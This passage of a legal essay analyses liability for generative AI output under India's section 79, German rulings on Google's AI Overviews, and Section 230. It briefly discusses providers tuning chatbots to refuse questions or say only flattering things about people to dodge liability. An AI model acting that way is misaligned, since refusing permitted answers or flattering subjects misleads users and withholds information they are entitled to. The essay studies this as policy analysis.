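Rule 2(1B) protects intermediaries that remove content in line with the Rules. The removal does not count against them under section 79(2)(a) or (b), even if software made the decision. Verma and Wahi (2026), in *Deepfakes, Due Diligence And The Good Samaritan Paradox*, describe the problem this solves, which is close to the one Prodigy faced in 1995. Without the rule, a company might build software that catches most intimate deepfakes within seconds, only for its lawyers to warn that using it could look like editorial selection and endanger the safe harbor.

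Verma and Wahi exaggerate how new the protection is. The 2021 Rules already had a similar proviso, and Section 230(c)(2) has protected good-faith removal in the US for three decades. They also call rule 2(1B) an express statutory carve-out, but a ministry wrote it, and a court that read section 79 differently would have to follow the Act rather than the rule.

Under Rule 2(1B), an AI provider can block or take down a fake video without having the removal held against it. But a claimant will argue that the provider selected or modified the information when its system generated the video, and the rule gives no protection for that.

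### Do duties on generation tools make their makers intermediaries?

According to SCC Online (2026) and Hogan Lovells, the ministry's new duties are addressed to intermediaries that offer generation tools. This could suggest that any company offering such a tool is an intermediary. Verma and Wahi seem to assume so, since they advise all companies with generative AI products to build in filters and metadata. The ministry appears to have made the same assumption in January 2026, when it threatened X with the loss of its section 79 protection over images made with the chatbot Grok, as Supreme Court Observer recounts. The required warning to users also refers to their "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" a tool to create content, which closely resembles the argument that the user is the originator.

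But that conclusion doesn't follow. A rule that hotels with swimming pools must employ lifeguards does not make every swimming pool a hotel. X is an intermediary for its users' posts whether or not Grok is one, and a social network that adds an image generator can have duties for both the posts and the generator. The ministry also has no power to widen Parliament's definition of an intermediary by assuming that somebody meets it.

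However, the Rules would have a large gap if a company that offers only an image generator were not an intermediary. The duties would not bind it, and the main penalty for breaking them is loss of a safe harbor that it would not have. A judge who wanted the Rules to work would have good reason to read the definition broadly. The wording allows this, because an intermediary includes anyone who "provides any service with respect to" another person's record.

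Even under this reading, an AI provider could meet the definition of an intermediary and still fail the conditions of section 79(2). It would then have an intermediary's duties but no protection for what its system writes. This gave OpenAI good reason to resist being classed as an intermediary in Calcutta, even apart from IndiaMART's demand for links.

### The government's answer and the review of section 79

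Manish Tewari, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked the government whether generative AI systems such as chatbots were intermediaries. He also asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines distinguishing systems that give access to other people's content from systems that generate their own.

Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, gave Parliament a written reply on July 29, 2026. He said that intermediary status and eligibility for the safe harbor both depend on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not commit to separate guidelines. Outlook India reports that the government said it was still consulting and would follow the usual legislative process if new laws became necessary.

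Prasada's answer is correct, because the Act classifies a company separately for each electronic record. One chatbot provider may therefore be an intermediary when it stores a user's uploaded file but not when it writes a reply. But he did not say which functions qualify, which was Tewari's question. A minister's reply does not bind the courts, so the *IndiaMART* trial could produce a more authoritative answer, unless Parliament amends the Act first.

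The government is considering an amendment to the Act, but it is aimed at social media. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (November 4, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that a platform whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts is "no longer just a pipeline". Under the proposal, only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep their present protection. The discussions were preliminary, and the amendment would require consultation.

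Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* adds that officials were considering whether platforms should give advance notice of major product changes. Two days after the Business Standard report, the digital-rights group SFLC.in (2026) published a statement on the possible loss of protection.

Officials also want people to be able to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. One official told Business Standard that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order. But the February Rules already give platforms two hours to act on a complaint about many of these images. Either the official had other cases in mind or the complaint procedure is not working well.

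The reported proposal concerns platforms that host users' posts, but the official's reasoning would apply even more strongly to chatbots. If arranging other people's posts is too active to qualify for the safe harbor, composing a new answer must be too. And if social networks lost their protection, an AI provider would gain little from comparing itself to one.

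## How have German courts applied the European hosting rules to generated answers?

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing false accusations that its AI search summaries had generated, and held that the summaries were Google's own statements. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's case over the same feature, which the court considered a new format for search results. The rulings are a useful comparison with the US and India because European law makes a host's protection depend on what the host knows.

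Article 6 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act protects a service from liability for information it stores for its users, as long as it doesn't know the information is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. A private complaint can therefore end the protection, which it cannot do under *Zeran* and usually cannot do under *Shreya Singhal*. Article 6(4) also lets courts order a protected host to stop or prevent a violation, so someone who only wants a false statement taken down relies mostly on national law.

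German courts can grant an injunction against a *Störer*, or interferer, without proof of fault. A direct interferer makes a harmful statement or adopts someone else's, while an indirect interferer only contributes to spreading it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that search engines need to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page might put search engine operators out of business. Operators also usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list.

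The same court had been stricter about autocomplete in 2013. It held that Google was responsible in principle for its suggestions because its own program had formed the word combinations, but that Google normally had to act only after receiving notice. The American court in *Obado*, by contrast, protected the same feature.

### The Munich judgment

LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich I Regional Court, concerned a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested when people typed the shop's name. An AI Overview at the top of the page stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the publishers lured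 customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly bought, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed names and web addresses to be hard to trace. A search six days later produced a similar answer, with the added claim that the company sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never happened.

Both answers cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers. The system had apparently confused the businesses, as in the merger version of the Larkfield Roofing example.

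The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on February 2, with a copy by email. Google replied that same day, saying it could not process complaints at that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through its online form. According to the publishers, a search on February 10 still produced an answer that was similar in important respects. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, and Google argued that an order was no longer necessary.

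The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and its algorithms might produce the accusations again. It prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, and did not limit the injunction to Germany. It rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because they had not shown that an alleged partnership with a debt collector was untrue, and the other because the sentence at issue appeared in neither overview.

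The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements for three main reasons. The overviews summarized and evaluated the search results in their own words and under their own headings, starting with "yes" and ending with advice to readers. Google had introduced the system, and nobody else could influence its algorithms.

The court wrote that, above all, the overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. No page connected the publishers with the dubious firms or accused them of frequently switching names.

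The court also argued that the search-engine rule would leave a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people would have no remedy against a falsehood that takes some investigation to expose. But much of this gap comes from limiting Google's duty to obvious violations. A duty to investigate every specific complaint would close most of it without treating Google as the author of the answers.

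The court seems to have recognized this. It said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It firmly rejected only the limit to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anybody. Headlines about direct liability therefore overstate how certain it is that Google was already liable on January 20, before anyone had complained.

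Google could not rely on Article 6(1) either, since it had done more than host other people's content. That finding probably made little difference to the injunction, because Article 6(4) would have allowed it against a host as well. The finding would matter much more if the publishers sued for damages.

### Links, disclaimers and customer reviews

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a statement that readers could disprove by further research. It relied on German press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives. The overview was also self-contained and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone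 knew they had to check every link.

Checking the links may not help readers much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis that the startup Oumi did for the New York Times. The analysis found that 91 percent of overviews written with Google's Gemini 3 model were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56 percent of the correct answers. So a reader who found no support for a claim could not conclude that it was false.

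A less noticed passage of the judgment concerns claims that come from third parties. Google had submitted online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders, and it argued that it had only made other people's statements available. The court found that reviews by unknown users did not prove the complaints were true. It also held that Google had adopted any such complaints by rewording them, since the overview's sentences did not appear verbatim in the reviews. On this reasoning, even a faithful summary of a customer's false review of Larkfield Roofing would be Google's own statement, whereas an American court applying the material contribution test would probably grant immunity.

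### The Berlin judgment

The company in LG Berlin II (2026) sells perfumes under well-known trademarks. People who asked Google for "scent twins" of a perfume, meaning cheaper imitations, received AI-written lists of sellers with links. The lists appeared in both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a version of Google Search in which users can ask the AI questions and follow-up questions. The company claimed trademark infringement and unfair competition, arguing that the lists promoted imitations under its brand names. Its case did not depend on the AI having invented anything.

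A company infringes an EU trademark only if it "uses" the mark. The Berlin court took its test from two judgments of the EU Court of Justice, *Google France* (2010) and *Louboutin* (2022), which require active conduct, control over the use, and use in the company's own commercial communication. It found that Google had not used the mark, because an attentive user would see the links and previews and understand that the AI was summarizing other people's pages. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence over the answers' content, which depended on which published information fitted the query, and that nothing suggested it favored its advertisers. The unfair competition claim failed mainly because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

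The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. This describes the technology better than the court did. But the trademark question is whether Google controlled the use of a particular brand name, and its general control of the system does not establish that it chose to mention these perfumes.

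### Do the rulings conflict?

The two results are compatible. The Munich overviews contained invented links between companies, while the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the Berlin texts mostly did not go beyond the ordinary results below them. The perfume company had also said it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a complaint, and the Berlin court did not discuss Article 6. A Berlin judge could therefore follow the Munich ruling in a case about an invented fraud without contradicting the perfume ruling.

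The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both asked whether Google had visibly taken responsibility for the content, and they gave opposite answers for nearly the same product. They also disagreed about whether Google influences what its AI writes. These disagreements matter most when the AI faithfully summarizes a source, because the Munich court would treat the rewording as Google adopting the content as its own, while the Berlin court would probably treat it as a search result.

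For invented claims, the Munich view is more convincing even if the Berlin court is right about how readers understand overviews. A reader who believes that an overview only summarizes the linked pages will assume that one of them contains the accusation, which makes an invented accusation more credible.

### Other rulings and appeals

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court considered a case brought by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview of a medical procedure. PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the case because the text was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview. The legal basis was competition law. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a false AI text could amount to obstructing a competitor under that law.

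Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, lists two more rulings. In September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the German protection for reputation, to a false statement invented by a chatbot. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on liability, which is a fair reading for invented statements, but he does not mention the Berlin ruling.

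The Aachen Regional Court has since supported the Munich reasoning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former university hospital professor who learned on August 28, 2026 that AI Mode was attributing another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He complained to Google that day, but Google declined to act, and it did not remove the text after a lawyer's letter either. On September 24 the court prohibited the three versions of the text that he had challenged.

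The Aachen court adopted the Munich court's view that AI search makes new statements, and stressed that Google had known of the error. It added that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have identified the mistake if given the doctor's objections. This test is questionable because a chatbot may agree with a mistaken objection. Comparing the answer with its sources would be a better test. As in Munich, Google had received two complaints, so the order does not settle what duties Google has before the first complaint.

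All of these decisions except Hamm's come from regional courts, which do not bind one another. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, but no appeal ruling had been reported by early December. Under German procedure, interim injunction cases cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice, so the Munich dispute could reach that court only through a full lawsuit, and the Hamm case may well reach it first.

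Neither the Munich nor the Berlin judgment cites an EU Court of Justice ruling on generated text. The closest guidance is the part of *Google France* on the hosting rule that Article 6 replaced. The EU Court said that protection depended on whether Google's role was neutral, and that any part it played in drafting an advertiser's message would be relevant. A company whose system drafts the whole message would struggle to call its role neutral.

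### Which arguments would work in the US and India?

Some of the Munich reasoning depends on German rules that decide a case once a company has no special protection. An interferer can face an injunction without being at fault. Google also had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and the court gave its freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm's opinion does not express any person's conviction. These rules would not help a claimant overcome Section 230 or section 79, but several of the arguments about authorship could.

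| Munich argument | Under Section 230 | Under section 79 |
|---|---|---|
| The overview used its own words and structure | Weak alone, because rewording is probably not a material contribution | Strong, because rewording looks like modifying the information |
| It made claims found in no source | Strong, because no other content provider supplied them | Strong, because they are not third-party information |
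| The search-engine rule would leave victims without a remedy | Supports a narrow reading of the text but cannot replace it | Rarely needed, because the conditions already exclude invented claims |
| People can use the internet without overviews | Little help, because the immunity does not depend on a service being essential | Little help, for the same reason |
| Readers need not check the links | Concerns the meaning of the statement rather than who supplied it | The same |

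The argument about unsourced claims is the easiest to use abroad, and *Wolf River* already rests on similar allegations. An American lawyer could compare the overview with every page it links to, as the Munich court did, to show that the accusation came from Google's system.

The argument that the injured person would otherwise have no remedy is harder to transfer to American law. German judges were free not to extend the search-engine rule because they had created it themselves. American judges have to apply a statute even when it leaves someone with nobody to sue, as Section 230 did in Zeran's case.

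## Which reasons for immunity still hold when the provider's own system writes?

Judges must apply Section 230 even where Congress's reasons for it fit badly, but legislators deciding whether to protect AI providers can ask whether those reasons still hold. Supporters of immunity for hosts usually give six:

- a host cannot review everything before it appears;
- fear of liability would make it remove lawful speech;
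- the older law penalized companies for moderating;
- early dismissal spares companies the cost of weak lawsuits;
- small firms could not enter the market without protection;
- the injured person can still sue whoever wrote the post.

The first two reasons apply to AI providers with some adjustment. The last fails when no human wrote the falsehood, and the other three depend on what the system did and on what a claimant would have to prove.

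### Volume and control

Prodigy's problem with volume is worse for a chatbot company because users expect an answer within seconds. Having an editor read every answer first would make the product too slow to be useful.

Critics think the volume of AI output is a reason for liability. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) use an error rate of about 10 percent and more than five trillion Google searches a year to calculate that AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview. They accept that most errors are harmless, but cite the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because an overview falsely called him a sex offender. They write that they are "OK with" liability making some uses of AI unprofitable.

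The better reply to the volume argument is that an AI provider has more control than a host. A host cannot change how its millions of users write, but a provider can test its chatbot before release and alter it afterward. If tests show that the model tends to invent criminal records for little-known people, the provider can retrain it, make it decline such questions or limit it to quoting sources. One such change can improve millions of answers. Volume is therefore a poor reason to excuse a provider from testing its system, even though a person can't be expected to check every answer.

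This control has limits. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues reviewed the available techniques and found none that guaranteed harmless output. Automated fact-checking gave inconsistent results, repeated checking was slow and expensive, and small changes to a prompt could defeat an instruction to be accurate. Models have improved since, but a provider still cannot predict every false sentence.

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that generative AI continues a development that began with search engines and social media, and that lawmakers should adapt the rules for those services, including liability shields. Generative AI does have a lot in common with those services, such as scale and reliance on algorithms, but a chatbot company's control over the words is much closer to a newspaper's than to a message board's.

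### Over-removal

The Fourth Circuit's warning about over-removal in *Zeran* still has strong supporters. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who was a lawyer at Google for ten years, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that fighting a complaint is expensive and that platforms have little reason to do it. Keller (2026) reports in *Statement of Daphne Keller* that people have asked Google to remove 7.8 million web pages from its results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", and that Google considered nearly half of these requests legally invalid. This is good evidence of unjustified complaints but weaker evidence of over-removal, because a company that recognizes a request as invalid can refuse it.

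AI providers have the same incentive, because a single answer earns them very little and a user who is refused useful information will hardly ever sue. Henderson and colleagues warn that a provider worried about defamation might tune its model to say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. Positive tuning would be tempting because it is easier than making the model accurate. By 2023, software could classify text as positive or negative with more than 97 percent accuracy on a popular test. A homeowner who asked about Larkfield Roofing would then hear only good things about the firm, even if it really had defrauded its customers.

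A chatbot's refusal to answer deprives readers of information, even though it doesn't silence an author as deleting a post does. Objections to over-removal have long included this loss. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court called a bookseller's self-censorship under legal pressure "a censorship affecting the whole public". A homeowner can still look for the original reports about a dishonest roofer, which makes the loss smaller, but people use chatbots largely to avoid that search.

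### A model with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the legal rule affects a provider's decision to filter. A chatbot gives one billion answers a month, and 100 of them are actionable, meaning that the person harmed would have a valid claim if there were no immunity. The provider can turn on a filter that stops 60 of those 100 answers but also blocks five million useful ones.

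Suppose each useful answer is worth 9 cents to the user and 1 cent to the provider. The filter then costs the provider $50,000 a month in lost revenue and costs society as a whole $500,000.

The filter is worth that loss only if the harm is serious enough. If the average harm is $5,000, the filter prevents $300,000 of harm, so society is better off without it. If the average is $20,000, it prevents $1.2 million, so society is better off with it. The legal rule affects which choice is cheapest for the provider, but not which is best for society.

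| Rule | Average harm $5,000 (best for society: filter off) | Average harm $20,000 (best for society: filter on) |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Off; victims bear $500,000 | Off; victims bear $2 million |
| Strict liability | On; provider pays $200,000 | On; provider pays $800,000 |
| Negligence | Off; victims bear $500,000 | On; victims bear $800,000 |

An immune provider leaves the filter off in both cases, because turning it on would lose $50,000 and save nothing. Under strict liability, the provider pays for every harmful answer, however careful it was. It turns the filter on in both cases, since $50,000 is less than either $300,000 or $1.2 million. When the average harm is $5,000, this is over-removal, because users lose more than the potential victims gain.

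Under negligence, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court that compared the harm with the full cost of the filter would require the filter only in the second case, and the provider would comply to avoid at least $1.2 million in damages. Negligence produces the right choice in both columns but leaves the remaining victims uncompensated. The court would also need figures, most of which only the provider has, and nobody really knows what a useful answer is worth.

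The example leaves out reputation, which gives even an immune provider some reason to filter. It also assumes that every victim sues and recovers the full loss. Many people would never learn what a chatbot had told a stranger about them, so actual liability would give providers less reason to filter than the table suggests.

Suppose a more careful check stops the same 60 harmful answers, blocks only 500,000 useful ones and costs $200,000 a month to run. Its total cost to society is $250,000, half that of the filter, but it costs the provider $205,000 instead of $50,000. If the average harm is $20,000, a provider facing strict liability or negligence would still choose the cruder filter, because both methods reduce its liability equally. Liability to victims gives a provider a reason to stop harmful answers, but not to avoid blocking useful ones. That incentive comes from dissatisfied customers,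 and in this example the provider bears only a tenth of the loss from blocked answers.

### Does the law penalize safer tuning?

Congress passed Section 230 partly because the court in *Stratton Oakmont* had penalized Prodigy for moderating its boards. Moderation can still bring a similar penalty under copyright law, which Section 230 does not affect. According to Keller, the video site Vimeo employed moderators to find illegal and hateful uploads, then spent well over a decade litigating whether those moderators had seen copyright-infringing videos and left them up.

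Henderson and colleagues argue that the law may create a similar penalty for AI providers in two ways, the first of which concerns immunity. A provider might be immune if its system quotes a web page encouraging suicide word for word, since somebody else wrote the page. If the provider tunes the system to write something safer in its own words, the provider may lose that immunity and become liable for the mistakes that remain. They say that companies which "put their head in the sand" may therefore do better than those that intervene.

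The second concerns proof of fault. To tune a model against false accusations, a company first has to find out that the model makes them. Its test records could help a plaintiff prove that it knew of the danger, while a company that never tested would have no such records.

The penalty on immunity applies mainly to a company that switches its system from quoting to writing its own sentences. Henderson and colleagues themselves think that even an untuned model that does this would usually lack immunity, so a company cannot gain immunity just by leaving such a model untuned. Under the material contribution test, tuning that makes answers safer should not count against the provider, because it does not contribute to what makes an answer unlawful.

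The problem of proof is more serious, because a provider's checks can become evidence of what it knew. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew of a fraud partly because the advertisements had passed its review. But general awareness that a model makes mistakes may not count as knowledge of a particular falsehood. Where the test is negligence, tuning can also help the provider show reasonable care. Courts could further reduce the advantage of ignorance by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge. Checking and tuning therefore add the most legal risk where liability depends on what the company actually knew.

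Henderson and colleagues look for an answer in Section 230(c)(2), which protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. They would read it to mean that trying to remove false speech does not make a provider liable if it would not otherwise be. The wording helps their reading because "otherwise objectionable" is broad enough to include a false accusation, and because (c)(2), unlike (c)(1), does not require that somebody else created the material.

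But (c)(2) only protects a service from being "held liable on account of" its effort to restrict material. It would be a good defense if Larkfield Roofing sued because a filter had blocked a favorable answer about the firm. It would not bar a claim over a false accusation that got past the filter, because the firm would be suing on account of the accusation. At most, (c)(2) supports a narrower rule that a court may not treat the filtering itself as the reason for liability.

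What counts as restricting material is also unclear. A filter that withholds a finished answer fits the phrase well, but training that makes the model less likely to write the answer fits less well, because there is no existing material to restrict. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that courts might not extend (c)(2) to a model that delivers messages its company has written.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* argues that (c)(2) reasonably corrected *Stratton Oakmont* and that the broad immunity in (c)(1) was unnecessary. But Stratton Oakmont sued over a message that Prodigy had left up, not one it had deleted, so (c)(2) alone might not have helped Prodigy. An AI provider that cannot use (c)(1) for the falsehoods its filters miss is in much the same position.

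Lawmakers could remove most of the penalty without granting immunity, by preventing plaintiffs from using safety tests and tuning as proof of fault. American evidence law already has a limited rule of this kind, under which plaintiffs generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to repairs a defendant made after the injury. That rule would not cover tuning done before the false answer. A broader rule could make it harder to prove that a company knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway, because test records may be the best evidence of that.

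### Early dismissal and *California v. Meta*

For many companies, the legal bill is a greater threat than the damages. Keller compares YouTube with Veoh, a smaller video site that faced very similar copyright claims. Both won on nearly identical grounds. YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, but Veoh went bankrupt.

The *Primer* from Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports cost estimates from lawyers who handle suits over users' posts. A motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000 but can cost $80,000, while defending a case through discovery costs $100,000 to $500,000 or more. Engine has an interest in these estimates, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the later costs, but the difference between the stages is plausible.

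Section 230 often saves a defendant time and money without changing who wins. Keller cites a study of cases in which platforms raised Section 230 as a defense. Courts relied mainly on it in only 42 percent of those cases, and in 28 percent they rejected the claims without needing to consider it.

AI providers would have the same legal bills. In the invented example, the chatbot earns $10 million a month, and damages under strict liability never exceed $800,000 with the filter on. But 400 weak lawsuits a month, at $25,000 each to dismiss, would use up all the revenue. Nothing suggests that people are suing at close to that rate, but the example shows why a company might fear weak lawsuits more than those with merit.

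Section 230 would end fewer AI cases early. A judge can usually see from the complaint that a user wrote a post, but may need the provider's records to find out whether a chatbot took an accusation from a web page, the prompt or neither. The provider would then have to go through discovery to establish its immunity, even though the immunity was supposed to spare it that process. A blanket immunity for all generated output would avoid this problem, but it would also bar valid claims.

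The Ninth Circuit's August 10, 2026 ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* made early dismissal less dependable for hosts too. The case arose from a large group of lawsuits by states, school districts and individuals who say that social media companies designed their products to addict children. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but allowed others to proceed. Meta appealed immediately instead of waiting for the case to end.

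Federal courts normally allow one appeal, after the final judgment. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that parties could otherwise prolong a case almost indefinitely by appealing each ruling separately. A narrow exception covers rulings that meet three conditions:

- they settle a question conclusively;
- the question is separate from the merits of the case;
- an appeals court could not effectively review the ruling after judgment.

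The decision depended mainly on the third condition. If a law gives a defendant the right not to face a lawsuit at all, an appeal after trial comes too late to protect that right. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 protects defendants only from liability. An appeals court can still enforce that protection after trial by reversing the judgment, so the panel dismissed the appeal.

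Meta had pointed to subsection (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. Meta argued that the first half would add nothing to the second unless it barred the lawsuit. Nguyen replied that Congress may have wanted to include suits for court orders as well as damages, or may have repeated itself to be safe. Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare defendants a trial, as in an antitrust statute that protects them from the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit", but Nguyen said the court had used the phrase loosely.

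The appeal also failed the other two conditions. Rogers had indicated that she might reconsider the issue later. And courts cannot separate Section 230 from the merits, because they must examine whether each claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's content. That inquiry would usually depend even more on the facts in a case about a chatbot's words.

EFF objects that the panel overlooked a passage in *Roommates.com* saying that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". It expects small services to respond by removing lawful posts whenever someone threatens to sue. The passage supports EFF's account of the law's purpose, but it did not concern the timing of appeals. Trial judges can still serve that purpose by dismissing weak claims promptly.

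Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) overstates the ruling in its title. A company that persuades the trial judge it is immune still avoids discovery, but one that fails has no right to appeal before trial. The ruling did not take away an established right. According to the Ninth Circuit, only the Tenth Circuit had squarely decided the question before, and it reached the same answer in 2016.

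They can still ask for permission to appeal early. Rogers refused it for one group of claims, and Meta did not ask for it on the others. The Northern District of California judge in *In re Apple Inc. App Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* approved an early appeal on his own initiative after rejecting part of a Section 230 defense.

The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that the panel also declined to delay the first federal trial, in which four states were suing Meta.

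The ruling matters more to AI providers than to ordinary hosts, because trial judges have little guidance on generated output and may refuse immunity while they wait for evidence. A provider that should have won would then have to pay for discovery or settle. But injured people also gain something from the rule. Meta's appeal, filed in 2024, took until August 2026, and few individuals could wait that long with their case suspended.

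### Small firms and investment

A startup can struggle to pay for even one lawsuit. Keller cites a reported average budget of $55,000 a month for all of an early-stage startup's expenses. By Engine's estimates, defending a single case through discovery would cost two to nine months of that budget.

In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli (2026) argues that broadly excluding generative AI from immunity would hurt startups most and strengthen established companies. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, similarly worries in its *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it* that frivolous claims could "decimate" open-source developers while the law remains unclear.

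These are good arguments for making weak lawsuits cheaper to end, but less good arguments for barring valid ones. At the hypothetical rate of one actionable answer in ten million, a small chatbot that gives a million answers a month would produce about one a year. A smaller chatbot would lead to less in damages, but each lawsuit would cost just as much to defend. Immunity would also protect the largest AI companies, which can afford to defend themselves. And an accusation from a small company's chatbot can ruin a roofing firm as easily as one from a large company's.

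Much of the evidence that Section 230 encouraged investment comes from the industry and its allies. *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick, 2019), which the trade group NetChoice co-published, compared the US with Europe, where hosts had to remove illegal content once they knew about it. From 2005 to 2007, American internet platforms attracted four to six times as much venture capital as European ones. Masnick halved that ratio because the US had a larger venture capital industry to begin with, and concluded that stronger protection had probably doubled or tripled investment.

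Masnick also reported that American platforms were five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million. But those figures compare the number of successful companies in each region. Adjusted for the 27,538 American and 12,381 European companies in the data, the ratios are about 2.6 and 3.9. These ratios still don't isolate the effect of the law, since American companies also had a large market with one main language.

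Music streaming offers a rough check on Masnick's theory, because American copyright law gives hosts conditional protection much like Europe's. European streaming companies raised about $900 million from 2000 to 2014, while American ones raised just over $300 million. This fits the theory, but a few companies such as Spotify and Deezer account for much of the European total.

Masnick acknowledged in Techdirt's *Don't Shoot The Message Board* (2019) that stronger protection brought little new investment in countries without an established startup industry, such as Argentina. The Copia Institute's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023) reported that investment fell after Germany imposed short removal deadlines on large websites and after Congress added the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230.

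The economist Josh Lerner used a better method to study a narrower question. He compared American and European investment in cloud computing before and after a 2008 copyright ruling that favored American providers, and estimated that the ruling had added $2 billion to $5 billion. The consulting firm NERA predicted that the US would lose 4.25 million jobs and $440 billion in output over ten years if protection for hosts were weaker, but its model relied on a survey of consumers' preferences. Project DISCO reports that 71 percent of investors in a poll said they would be uncomfortable funding intermediaries with weaker protection, though investors have an obvious interest in saying so.

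This evidence makes it likely that legal protection helped platforms raise money, but it doesn't show how much. It is also a poor guide to AI. R Street's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned in late 2023 that a bill to exclude generative AI "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". Investors have since put enormous sums into AI companies without any assurance that Section 230 covers them. Some may be counting on protection later, and the money has favored large companies, so this investment doesn't settle how small ones would fare without immunity. Still, immunity looks much less essential than R Street suggested.

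### Victims with nobody to sue

Host immunity is easier to defend because the injured person can still sue whoever wrote the post. Techdirt says the point of Section 230 is to put responsibility on the person who broke the law. In practice, that person is often impossible to find. Zeran never learned who had posted the T-shirt advertisements, and in testimony that Masnick quotes, Cox recalled that Stratton Oakmont could not locate the person who wrote the message on Prodigy. A defender of immunity for AI providers could therefore say that Congress has always accepted that some victims will have no remedy.

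But in both of those cases somebody had written the lie. Such people can sometimes be identified, and that risk gives others a reason to be careful. If a chatbot invents a fraud lawsuit against Larkfield Roofing, no person wrote the accusation. Immunity would then protect the only party that could compensate the firm or stop the accusation from appearing again. The Munich court had the same concern when it refused to apply the search-engine rule to AI Overviews.

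Some advocates of protection would hold the user responsible instead. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Miers took this view in 2023. R Street gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to assume the actor Tony Danza dislikes puppies and make up a reason. The user could then publish a sentence from the answer as fact, without its disclaimers. Danza could sue that user, so the usual argument for host immunity still applies.

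It does not work when a homeowner asks whether Larkfield is honest, reads an invented accusation and hires someone else. The homeowner has done nothing wrong, but the firm has lost a customer. Henderson and colleagues note that a user who repeats a chatbot's claim, knowing it may be false, could be liable. That would help the firm only if a user repeated the accusation. The customers who reportedly canceled contracts with Wolf River had merely believed what they read.

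Whether Larkfield could sue anyone besides the provider depends on how the falsehood arose. It could sue the reviewer if the chatbot had quoted or faithfully summarized a false review, and the rival if the chatbot had polished the rival's lie. If the system had invented the accusation or created it by merging two accurate pages, Larkfield could sue only the provider. Miers, who no longer thinks that Section 230 covers providers, told Reason that generative AI will eventually need an immunity of its own.

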